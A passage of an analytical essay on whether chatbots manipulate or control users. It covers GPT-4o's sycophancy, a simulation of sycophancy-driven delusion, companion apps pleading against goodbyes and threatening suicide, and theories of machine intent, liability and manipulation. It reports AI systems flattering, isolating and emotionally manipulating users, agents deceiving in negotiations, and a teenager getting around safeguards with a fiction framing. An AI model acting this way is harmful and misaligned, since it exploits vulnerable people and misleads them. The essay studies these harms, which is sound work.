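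Before the launch, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the people who tried the update in a small live test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to launch. It had used approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had gone well. Approval is a poor test for sycophancy because people can like a model that flatters them.

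OpenAI's account is more credible because it admits a mistake, though nobody outside the company could check it. It is also of limited help in explaining the lawsuits, because the update was in general use for less than a week, while Zane Shamblin's conversations went on for months. If approval training affected those conversations, it did so mostly through other versions of the model, in which the main reward signal presumably limited flattery more effectively.

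OpenAI said in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But it also moves training from the single-reply objective towards the whole-conversation one, and the chatbot that cut Ruth off from her sister did better over ten replies. If OpenAI asks Ruth how satisfied she is while she still relies on the chatbot, training on her answer may reward that reliance. Her answer after some time away would be better evidence, for the same reason that the judges in *Allcard* cared about what Miss Allcard did after she left the sisterhood.

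### How agreement can add up to a delusion

A chatbot can do lasting harm even if its training takes only the next reply into account. Suppose Ruth thinks it as likely as not that her sister is cheating her out of an inheritance. She regards her chatbot as a fair source. Each of its replies mentions something that supports her suspicion, and she judges that she would be twice as likely to hear it if the suspicion were true. By Bayes' rule, each reply doubles the odds, so ten replies raise them from even to 1,024 to 1, and she becomes more than 99.9 per cent sure that her sister is cheating her.

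Ruth's arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly counts ten replies as ten independent pieces of evidence. The chatbot mentioned these things because she already suspected her sister.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this idea in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user is an "ideal Bayesian", meaning that she makes no errors in updating her beliefs on what she takes the evidence to be. She wants to know which of two claims is true and starts out undecided. In each round she voices one of them, and the more she believes a claim, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each of which has a three-in-five chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. When it replies impartially, it picks a fact at random and reports it accurately. When it replies sycophantically, it says whatever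 will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up.

With those numbers, each reply multiplies the odds by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, so she needs twelve more replies on one side than on the other to be 99 per cent sure. Sycophancy helps her reach that certainty because once she leans towards a claim, she voices it more often, and the chatbot then confirms it more often.

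For each level of sycophancy, Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and half the time when every reply was. When every reply is sycophantic, nothing the chatbot says depends on the truth, so the opinion the user voices first determines what she ends up believing. For comparison, they also ran a chatbot that made up answers at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled her too, but less often at every level, so the falsehoods alone do not account for the effect.

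They then restricted the sycophant to true facts. Delusions became less common, but they still increased with sycophancy. Although the facts favour the truth on average, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the two points the wrong way, because 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64. So if the user states the false claim, a chatbot that is always sycophantic can usually find a true fact that supports it. An impartial chatbot would mention a misleading fact only 40 per cent of the time.

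Warning the user also helped, but not completely. In this version, she knew exactly how a sycophant chooses its replies and estimated from experience how sycophantic her chatbot was. She did much better than a trusting user, but she still became deluded significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when between a tenth and half of the replies were sycophantic. Above half, the flattery was so obvious that she learned to ignore it. A sycophant that told a warned user only the truth misled her more often than one that could invent things, probably because there are fewer signs that true facts have been selected. Chandra and colleagues note that Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs from November 2025, came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him and carried on anyway.

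This user is ideal only in how she reasons, because all her evidence comes from the chatbot. She never rings her sister or asks a lawyer, either of whom might tell her something that didn't depend on what she had just said. A group that practises what Lifton called milieu control has to shut out other voices, but the simulation starts without any. It therefore shows how agreement could delude someone who is already isolated in this sense. It doesn't show why she would become isolated, or how often agreement deludes real people. It does establish that the process needs no plan. As Chandra and colleagues point out, their chatbot has no goal of convincing the user of anything and only tries to validate what she has just said.

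### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Sycophancy doesn't obviously explain why a chatbot would beg someone to stay, because begging isn't agreeing. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps. In five of the apps, they found what they classed as emotional manipulation in 374 of the 1,000 replies. The rate was 59 per cent at PolyBuzz, 57 at Talkie, 31 at Replika, 26.5 at Character.ai and 13.5 at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is built around wellbeing, produced none.

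The definition is broad. It includes making users feel that they were leaving too soon, which was the most common type, and a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" at the end of an evening. Even without that type, at least 246 of the 1,000 answers would still count. Some companions claimed to need the user, and others described physically holding the user back.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such lines work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received a plain farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded that it needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages. People who stayed longer seemed to do so out of curiosity or anger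 rather than enjoyment. In a sample of 250 who had kept writing after one of these lines, three-quarters said again that they were leaving.

A minute and a half is far from coercive control, and these people had an "End Conversation" button in front of them. In a further experiment, people read one of these farewells and judged the app. Pleading and physical restraint made them much more inclined to stop using it and to warn others. The promise of one more thing did not, although people saw it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Training on users' complaints might therefore remove the crude lines and keep the one that works best.

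Controlling behaviour can be much worse in longer relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion when they were 18 to 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Companions ended turn after turn with a question. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it had begun to wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman who was about to delete her app said the farewell conversation made her second-guess everything. Another told her companion that she wanted to break up, and it threatened to kill itself.

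Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these companions to hold on to users. Their interviews are good evidence of how the companions' behaviour feels to users, at least those willing to discuss it, but users cannot see how a company trained or instructed a model. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from how its models behave, and that conclusion is no better supported.

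### Other sources of the same behaviour

A language model learns from human writing before anybody rates its replies, and that writing includes many scenes in which one lover begs another to stay. Chai trained its 2023 chatbot further on novels because Irvine and colleagues had found that training on ordinary conversations made it bland. In one line that De Freitas and colleagues took from the apps, the companion grabs the user by the arm, and the action appears between asterisks, as in online role play. A model playing an infatuated girlfriend could produce such a line by imitation, even if nobody had rewarded it for keeping users talking.

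The persona a companion is given also matters. The companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had created on Character.ai, based on a figure in a book who had a mental illness. The woman who dated him didn't know the book. He was also possessive, and told her to change her dress before a party. These are well-known signs of a controlling partner, and they may result from a model playing that role well.

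| Behaviour | Evidence about the cause | Does training on approval explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 | OpenAI's own account | In part: thumbs data probably added to the effect of other changes |
| Harmful advice to gameable users | Williams and colleagues compared the model before and after training | Yes, for simulated users |
| "Bye! Sending Love!" | It appeared when Han and colleagues put too much weight on hearts | Yes |
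| Agreement that feeds a delusion | A simulation by Chandra and colleagues | It can explain the agreement; the user's reasoning does the rest |
| Resisting a goodbye | What the apps wrote, not how companies trained them | Unknown: rewards for keeping users writing would fit better |
| Threatening suicide | A user-made character based on a mentally ill one | Probably not: the persona may be enough |

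A company that rewards replies for keeping people writing has an incentive to resist goodbyes. Yet Chai, which published such a method in 2023, resisted goodbyes least often of the five apps that resisted them at all. Chai may have changed its system by the time of the audit. Its method also only chooses among four drafts, so it can send a plea only if one of them contains it. Still, Chai's low rate is a reason not to infer a company's training target from its chatbot's behaviour. Flourish's rate of zero shows that a companion app needn't resist goodbyes, but De Freitas and colleagues don't establish whether training, instructions or the choice of character made the difference.

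An experiment could test how much a chatbot's resistance to goodbyes comes from training on ratings and how much comes from the character it is told to play. Researchers would give a model the same character and instructions before and after its training on ratings, and count how often each version resisted a user's goodbye. They would then change the character and keep the model the same. For commercial apps, this would usually require the company's help.

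Sometimes an ordinary business decision is also involved. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed had a companion that blocked her whenever they quarrelled, so she had to win it back. The app limited her free messages each day, and in an argument she used them up quickly and then had to pay. Someone at the company chose the limit, but it isn't clear that anyone chose the quarrels. They may come from romance novels, in which case the company profits from them by coincidence. Or they may come from training that rewarded the companion for keeping users writing. In that case it quarrels with her partly because quarrelling makes her write more, even if nobody at the company has noticed.

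## Could the model or the company count as intending it?

Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT presented itself to their son as the only confidant who understood him, according to Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a commentary by a public defender who takes the family's side. Controlling partners say such things to stop someone from confiding in anyone else. Suppose Ruth's chatbot tells her, after a quarrel with her sister, that only it understands her. Two kinds of system could have written this. The first, the habitual chatbot, learned in training that such replies score well with lonely people, and it produces them as automatically as it spells words. The second, the planner, predicts how Ruth will behave over the next few weeks and picks the reply because it will make her rely on the chatbot.

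### Intention without consciousness

Researchers have proposed several definitions of intention that could apply to a machine whether or not it is conscious. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that this definition implies nothing about the system's mind or moral status. They want a concept of intent as well as incentive because a model may have an incentive to isolate Ruth and never act on it, perhaps because it had too little training. It may also try out replies at random and happen to send a harmful one, which looks more like an accident than manipulation.

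The planner clearly meets this definition. The habitual chatbot is harder to classify, because Carroll and colleagues contrast accidents with deliberate, systematic patterns, and the chatbot's reply is systematic but not deliberate. They introduced intent to identify systems that reliably act on an incentive to manipulate, which the habitual chatbot does. But it doesn't reason about an objective, so it has no intent under the wording of their definition.

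In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) distinguish intending an action from intending its outcome. An agent intends an action if it has an alternative and, given its beliefs and preferences, expects the action to turn out at least as well as any other. Roughly, it also intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the action made no difference to that outcome.

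The ratings Ruth gave her chatbot earlier show how this works. Let "only I understand you" have the same effect as the remark that her sister had never understood her, which led to a total of 7.7 over ten replies, against 6.0 for the suggestion to ring her sister. The planner prefers the higher total. Now imagine that Ruth will come to rely on the chatbot whichever reply it sends, so that she rates the nine later replies 0.8 in either case:

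"Ring your sister", with Ruth's reliance guaranteed: 0.6 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.8

If her reliance were guaranteed either way, the planner would do better to suggest the phone call. It therefore sent the other reply to make her rely on it, so on this test it intended her reliance.

Whether the planner also intended to separate Ruth from her sister depends on why Ruth comes to rely on the chatbot. If she turns to it because she has lost contact with her sister, the separation is the planner's means of making her rely on it, so the planner intends the separation too. If she would rely on the chatbot just as much while ringing her sister every Sunday, the planner would have sent the same reply, and the separation is a side effect.

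The test also matters for the cases that ended in suicide. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who operates on a man with lung cancer, knowing the operation may kill him. The doctor intends to affect whether the patient lives but does not intend his death. Similarly, a planner rewarded for long conversations could intend a user's dependence, but it would not intend the user's death, because that would end the conversation.

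The test is harder to apply to the habitual chatbot, because it needs an agent with beliefs and preferences. We could take the chatbot's preferences from the reward used in training, but the finished model may contain no estimate of what Ruth will do next. If its training considered only single replies, and we still credit it with a preference for high ratings, then guaranteeing Ruth's reliance would not change what it does, so at most it intends to please her.

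Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. A system directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw by its own estimate that the action could cause it, and aimed at it. The aim may be explicit, meaning that the system desired the result. It may also be implicit, which requires only that some other action was, by the system's own estimate, less likely to cause the result. (Carroll and colleagues paraphrase the last condition as a benefit to the system, which leaves out the implicit version.)

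Ashton defends the implicit version by arguing that courts cannot observe a defendant's thoughts. Someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head can hardly deny that he meant to harm him. But this version covers far too much. A man with toothache who goes to the dentist knows that it will hurt and could have stayed at home, so under this version he would be aiming at the pain. Ashton uses the same man to illustrate oblique intent, which covers the nearly certain side effects of something a person does intend. If an implicit aim is enough for direct intent, oblique intent is almost redundant as a separate category.

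*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) takes the opposite view and counts a result as intended only if the agent desires it. On that view, a planner did not intend to end Ruth's friendship with her sister if it foresaw that result but was indifferent to it. Ashton warns in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) that a narrow definition lets people label unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects. Oblique intent seems a sensible compromise, since it would count the end of the friendship as intended if the planner judged it almost certain.

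The habitual chatbot has trouble meeting Ashton's definition because the definition requires foresight. Some systems learn from rewards without building an explicit model of how the world will respond. Ashton says that these systems do not explicitly plan more than one step ahead, but that they plan implicitly, because they learn from rewards which situations are worth reaching. So the case for attributing intention to a habitual chatbot would be stronger if it had been trained on whole conversations than if it had been trained on single replies.

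Carroll and colleagues also describe a test by Kenton and others, who define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt if its actions affected the world differently. If Ruth came to hate being told that only the chatbot understands her, and left whenever she read it, the planner would try something else to keep her. The habitual chatbot would keep saying it until its makers retrained it on ratings from people who react as Ruth now does, so whether it adapts depends on whether we count training as part of the system.

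Adapting to different users isn't enough to pass this test either. The model Williams and colleagues trained gave bad advice only to users who would reward it, but its training included both kinds of user, so it could have learned a separate response to each. A stricter experiment would change users' reactions in a way the model had never encountered and check whether it found a new way to keep them.

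| Definition | Habitual chatbot | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | No: it is reliable but does not reason about an objective | Yes |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Intends at most to please Ruth | Intends her reliance, and her separation from her sister only if that is the means |
| Ashton | Doubtful: it may foresee nothing | Yes, including foreseen side effects if an implicit aim is enough |
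| Kenton and others | No, unless retraining counts as adapting | Yes, if it finds another way to keep her |

### Do chatbots plan about their users?

Real chatbots may fall anywhere between these two. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues cited some evidence that language models infer and represent hidden states of the people who wrote their training text, such as what a writer believed, but they noted that other researchers disputed it. In one study they mention, a model trained only on transcripts of a board game appeared to keep track of the board position. A model would need to keep track of Ruth's mood in a similar way to plan to change it, but it could also do so just to answer her sensibly.

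More recent evidence comes from two experiments on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) gave agents a goal and then made things go wrong repeatedly. In fifty trials, no agent drifted from its goal, though some gave up trying to achieve it. Some switched programming languages or wrote cryptographic code by hand to get around an obstacle. In the other experiment, agents that had to negotiate used deception to advance their objectives.

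The negotiation is closer to Ruth's case, because a deception works only if the other side believes it. But the agents already had something to negotiate for, whereas nobody told Ruth's chatbot to make her dependent. Models' training data also includes many negotiations in which people bluff, so an agent could bluff out of habit. Gervais and Nay say that the persistence they observed does not establish machine intent. Their results make it harder to argue that current models cannot pursue a goal by misleading someone, but they do not show that a chatbot in an ordinary conversation is doing so. The written reasoning in the Williams experiment does not show this either, because it may not have produced the replies it accompanied.

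### Is machine intent only a manner of speaking?

The law professors Ayres and Balkin hold in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that present AI systems do not have intentions in the way humans do. A sceptic could add that we also say a thermostat wants the room to be warm, without meaning it literally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of an intended action seems to fit any program that picks the option with the highest score, yet few people think a route planner intends anything when it sends them down the motorway.

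Even so, speaking this way can be useful. If Ruth's reliance is the planner's aim, we can predict that it will try guilt or curiosity when flattery stops working. That aim also explains why such different messages belong together. Wiener needed the husband's intention for the same reason, because without it nothing connected the towel on the table with what he did on his honeymoon. Nothing in the habitual chatbot itself would connect its flattery with its pleading, although its training might.

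The sceptic has a stronger case about blame. The husband could see that his wife was terrified, and he could have treated that as a reason to stop. None of the four definitions requires a system to be capable of this. Gervais and Nay, who want the law to treat some AI behaviour as intentional, also refuse to attribute guilt to a machine, because punishment requires someone we can meaningfully blame. So a planner could have the aim that coercive control requires if that aim only has to organise the conduct, but not if the controller must be answerable for it.

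### What the company wanted, knew and failed to find out

People who object to saying that a machine intends something often say that a company does, although a company has no mind either. When courts convict a company of a crime that requires intent, they attribute to it what its people knew and wanted. This fiction has a better basis than the fiction that a thermostat has intentions, because it refers to people who could have decided differently.

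A company can want customers to spend longer with its chatbot without wanting to isolate them. If it knows that longer use isolates some of them and carries on without good reason, it is reckless. If it does not know because it failed to make checks that a reasonable company would have made, it may be negligent. Gervais and Nay add wilful blindness, a doctrine under which courts treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it. A company is wilfully blind only if it already suspects what it would find, so forgetting to run a test does not count.

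The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. They accused the company of "prioritizing corporate profits over child safety" and of failing to warn about known dangers, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. These accusations are that OpenAI knew about a danger, not that it wanted anyone to die.

The most striking evidence of knowledge in Orlins's account is that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. Orlins concludes that "the system knew". That conclusion is premature, because a program can score a message without anyone at the company seeing it. American courts sometimes combine what different employees know and attribute the total to the company, but if no employee saw the flags, there is no knowledge of them to combine. The flags do support constructive knowledge, because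 OpenAI, like Ruth's boyfriend abroad, had all the messages and could have read them.

Orlins also reports that in February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI revised its rules for ChatGPT and removed self-harm from the list of content the chatbot was not allowed to engage with. This may be better evidence than the flags, because somebody must have decided on it. If the people responsible understood the danger to suicidal users and went ahead without good reason, they were reckless. If they did it to keep such users talking, they at least intended the engagement that the Raines blame for Adam's death. But they could also have had a humane reason, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss self-harm may turn away people who need help. The new rules alone aren't enough to show which reason OpenAI had.

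Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April, and the share of them about self-harm rose tenfold. Orlins attributes this to the new rules, but it could equally have happened because Adam was becoming more desperate. Figures for one user are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

In its answer to the complaint, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of it. Thubron reports that the company pointed to its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. It also said that the family's lawyers had quoted selectively from the chats, and that Adam had told ChatGPT he first had suicidal thoughts at 11. According to Orlins, OpenAI argued that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he got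 around its safeguards by claiming he was inventing a character for a story. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using the chatbot the way it was programmed to act.

The word "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with the rest of this answer. A company has foreseen a use if it forbids that use in its terms and builds a chatbot that recommends a crisis line when suicide comes up. OpenAI's stronger argument is that it expected suicidal users, took precautions for them, and could not have known how the precautions would fail. A court would need to know what the company's tests had shown about conversations as long as Adam's to assess that argument.

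What the company knew at the time also matters. OpenAI publicly admitted that the GPT-4o update had been sycophantic after Adam died on 11 April 2025, so the admission is poor evidence of what the company knew while he was alive. Later plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI had been warned. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026, eight months after the Raines sued. His parents say that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI could flag dangerous conversations or restrict users but failed to intervene.

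Even so, Tech Justice Law (2026) described this suit and two others as accusing OpenAI of negligence when it announced them in October 2026. This is not an admission that the company knew nothing, since lawyers have little reason to prove recklessness if negligence is enough to win.

No court appears to have decided what OpenAI knew. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let a suit proceed on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg. Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI had objected that the suit overlapped with one in the state courts on behalf of the mother's estate. The judge ruled on that overlap, not on anyone's state of mind.

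The closest ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a 14-year-old who killed himself after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot. Gervais and Nay read the ruling as relying partly on the idea that the defendants knew or should have known that users could become emotionally dependent. But the judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, and at that stage an American court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The ruling shows that a family can bring such a claim, but it doesn't establish that the company had this knowledge.

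### Borrowing an intention

If the law requires an intention and nobody had one, a court could attribute one to the chatbot or its maker. It could base this on what the programmer was thinking. Ashton describes a Singapore case in which a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, left the market empty except for offers from a trading program owned by a firm, B2C2. B2C2's trades with some of the exchange's customers went through at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled them and argued that the contracts were void because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew or should have known this. The program always gave the same output for the same input, so the court considered what its programmer had been thinking when setting the price nine months earlier. Quoine lost because it could not establish that the programmer knew only a mistaken buyer would ever accept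 that price.

This method suits a program whose author chose the price. Nobody at a chatbot company chose the words "only I understand you", so examining what the engineers were thinking would probably reveal nothing about Ruth or anyone in her position.

Gervais and Nay argue that if developers deliberately build a chatbot to increase engagement or simulate concern, courts may treat the resulting influence as intentional in product liability. If the chatbot then keeps people talking by exploiting their emotional vulnerabilities, they call the harm "the successful execution of the design goal". Long conversations do fulfil the goal of engagement, but the harm is not necessarily part of it. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, a company that would still have sold the same chatbot if it isolated nobody did not intend the isolation, unless isolating people was how the chatbot kept them talking.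 Gervais and Nay's argument also depends on the company having trained the chatbot for engagement, which plaintiffs would have to prove.

For other cases, Gervais and Nay suggest five factors: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design invites reliance, how opaque it is, and where the company deploys it. The last two have little to do with anyone's aims. A chatbot does not become more purposeful because nobody can explain its replies or because children use it. Both are good reasons to hold a company responsible, and Gervais and Nay openly treat legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. But a judge who attributes intention on these grounds has already decided who should answer for the harm, so the attributed intention can't be evidence that the chatbot controlled anyone.

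Ayres and Balkin propose a simpler presumption, that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. They support it with an American tort rule that someone who knows a result is certain or substantially certain counts as intending it. Their presumption goes much further because it also covers results that are foreseeable but not substantially certain. For example, it was foreseeable that some users would become dependent on a warm chatbot that was always available, even though this was far from certain for any particular user.

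### A risky agent without intentions

Ayres and Balkin's more important proposal does not depend on intention, real or attributed. They compare an AI program to an agent that acts for someone else and creates risks but has no intentions. They therefore argue that the law should require the people who design, train and deploy the program to take reasonable care, or hold them to a stricter standard where it would hold a human to one. A company that offers a chatbot for work that requires the highest loyalty to a client would owe the client that loyalty.

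Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires proof of a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that someone accused of making threats online understood that they were threatening. Otherwise people might censor themselves for fear of prosecution. A chatbot has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

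The company behind the chatbot could be sued, though, and to avoid this it might make the chatbot end any conversation in which someone mentions being lonely. Ayres and Balkin consider the interests of listeners, but reply only that the law does not excuse a malicious libel just because people want to read it. That does not help the lonely person whose harmless conversation the company cuts off. A better reply would be that reasonable care includes care for her, so a company that abandons everyone in distress is not taking reasonable care.

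Ayres and Balkin apply their approach to defamation and copyright, but the duties they list for defamation would fit the Raine case well. Designers would have to choose training material carefully, test for risks, filter harmful output and keep updating the system. They would also be responsible for foreseeable misuse. A warning would not excuse a careless design, so OpenAI could not rely on its terms of service alone.

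### Harm that no engineer foresaw

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to be warm. Its engineers test for flattery, bad medical advice and replies that encourage suicide, and find nothing alarming. They never test what it says to people who have quarrelled with their families. After about 300 messages, the chatbot starts telling such people that only it understands them, and one of them, Ruth, stops speaking to her sister.

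If we asked what the engineers intended, we would find only that they wanted the chatbot to be warm. The other approaches depend on whether the harm was foreseeable, which depends on how we describe it. Nobody foresaw that Ruth would give up her sister after 300 messages, but people have known since the 1960s that users become attached to chatbots. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, recalls that Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot Eliza, was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it. Krook argues that vulnerable people will foreseeably trust human-like chatbots and rely on them for advice.

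The broader description seems fairer to Ruth, because a company that took the known risk of dependence seriously would have tested long conversations with lonely people, and would probably have found the reply. But a description can also be too broad. Gervais and Nay base part of their case for recklessness on developers' awareness that their systems may behave unpredictably. If that awareness were enough, every harm would count as foreseen and every developer as reckless. To count as reckless, the company should at least have had reason to expect harm of this general kind.

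If the company did run those tests, for months and with people very like Ruth, and the reply never appeared, then it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the harm, even in the broader sense. It was therefore not negligent, and there is no basis for presuming an intention. Ruth might still try strict liability for a defective design. However, under the Restatement, an influential summary of American law that Gervais and Nay cite, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative could have reduced its foreseeable risks. A court that followed that test would rule against her, even if it agreed that the chatbot had caused her to lose her sister.

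## Can there be manipulation without an intention to manipulate?

If a careful company's chatbot cut Ruth off from her sister, and nobody at the company wanted or foresaw it, a court might find no one at fault. The chatbot could still have manipulated her. Manipulation matters to the question of control because neither Tom nor the chatbot threatens Ruth. If they control her, they do it through what she believes and feels.

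Philosophers often place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, and coercion, which forces her to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, many medical ethicists think that manipulating a patient makes her consent invalid, but there is far less agreement about how to tell whether an influence is manipulative.

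### What a manipulator has to want

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) includes a story about B. F. Skinner, a psychologist who studied how rewards shape behaviour. His students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he took a step towards the door, and before long he was lecturing from the hallway. Suppose instead that they had made no agreement, and were more attentive when he stood near the door simply because they could hear him better there. Skinner would have ended up in the same place, but it would be odd to say that his students had manipulated him.

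Robert Noggle holds that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. For example, a belief should fit the evidence, and fear should fit the danger. The philosopher Michael Klenk explains in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the ideals that count are the manipulator's own, just as a liar says what he himself thinks is false. On this account, Tom doesn't manipulate Ruth when he repeats bad stories about her friends, because he believes them and thinks she should too. He does manipulate her when he hides her friends' messages, if he wants her to think they have stopped writing.

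Marcia Baron sets a weaker requirement. She borrows the idea of a mental element from criminal law. In manipulation, she thinks, it is an aim to get someone to do something, combined with too little concern for that person as an agent who makes up her own mind. The manipulator doesn't have to want his target to make a mistake. So Tom can manipulate Ruth even with stories he believes, if he means to keep repeating them until she gives in, whatever she thinks. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University post by the philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson, attributes a very similar view to most people who work on the subject.

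Kate Manne argues that a manipulator's motive can be unconscious. Suppose Ruth's mother sighs whenever Ruth mentions going away for Christmas. Her mother would sincerely deny wanting Ruth to feel guilty, but she sighs at nothing else, and she stops as soon as Ruth agrees to stay. Most of us would conclude that she has a motive she doesn't recognise. Manne's view broadens the idea of intention but keeps it, because the mother's own motive still explains what she does.

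Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online influence, define manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, quotes them as explaining that the target isn't conscious of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. They add that manipulators succeed only if the target is unaware of their "machinations", a word that implies deliberate scheming.

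Some manipulation is done openly, though. In a case Klenk takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, Adams wants to beat Wilson, a recovering alcoholic, to a promotion. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he doesn't hide why. Eventually she relapses. The plaintiff Allan Brooks kept using his chatbot after he came to suspect that it was flattering him. The hidden-influence view implies that his suspicion ended the manipulation, which seems wrong if the flattery still worked on him.

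Klenk also objects that the view makes manipulation depend on what the victim notices instead of on what the manipulator does. This objection is weaker than the example of Adams. A lie that nobody believes deceives nobody, and we can likewise say that someone tried to manipulate Ruth and failed. Klenk's practical worry is better. If influence stops being manipulation once the target spots it, a company could answer complaints about its chatbot by telling users to be more alert.

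### Judging the influence by what it does

Anne Barnhill keeps Noggle's ideals but doesn't require an attempt. On her account, manipulating someone means directly influencing her beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals in a way that typically goes against her interests. Allen Wood goes further and accepts that manipulation can occur without a manipulator. His view would fit Ana's insomnia group, which drew her away from everyone else although none of its six members planned it.

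People who design AI systems have practical reasons to like accounts of this kind. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes a proposal by Kenton and colleagues to count an influence as manipulation if it bypasses someone's rationality, tricks them or pressures them. Kenton and colleagues chose a wide definition for safety and conceded that it might be too wide. That is sensible for an engineer deciding what to test, because a false alarm takes little time to check. It is less convincing as an account of manipulation, since a case that any one of the three criteria wrongly includes will count as manipulation. For instance, we believe most of what other people tell us without thinking it over, which could count as bypassing our rationality, but they are not usually manipulating us.

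Pepp and colleagues support the objection with two cases. In the first, a streak of mud frightens a superstitious walker. Suppose she takes it for an omen and turns back. Her fear doesn't fit the danger and makes her miss an afternoon in the hills, but the mud has not manipulated her.

In the second case, Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship in which both partners drank too much. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he suddenly feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk and relive the early days. The stranger, who was only eating her dinner, has influenced his desires without giving him any reason to drink.

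The two cases work best together. An effects-based account could exclude the mud by adding that only people can manipulate, although Wood would not want that addition. It would still have to count the stranger as a manipulator, because the stranger is a person and did set off the desire.

### Why the behaviour is there

Requiring an intention would exclude both the mud and the stranger. Pepp and colleagues think this excludes too much. They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds a program to recommend videos and advertisements that will interest people. The program measures interest by how long people watch and what they click. After some training, it shows Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos calling for insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others are repelled, but both keep watching. Although the engineer did not foresee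 this, it is tempting to say that something has manipulated these people, particularly those who hate what they are watching.

Their solution is the explanatory condition. A behaviour manipulates people only if it tends to influence them in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and that tendency is part of why it occurs. The program shows the videos partly because such videos get people to watch more than they would choose to on reflection. The stranger's face affects Daniel, but that effect is no part of why the stranger looks that way. The condition also correctly distinguishes between the students in the Skinner case. Those who conspired paid attention near the door because it would move Skinner, while those who could hear better there would have paid attention whether or not he moved.

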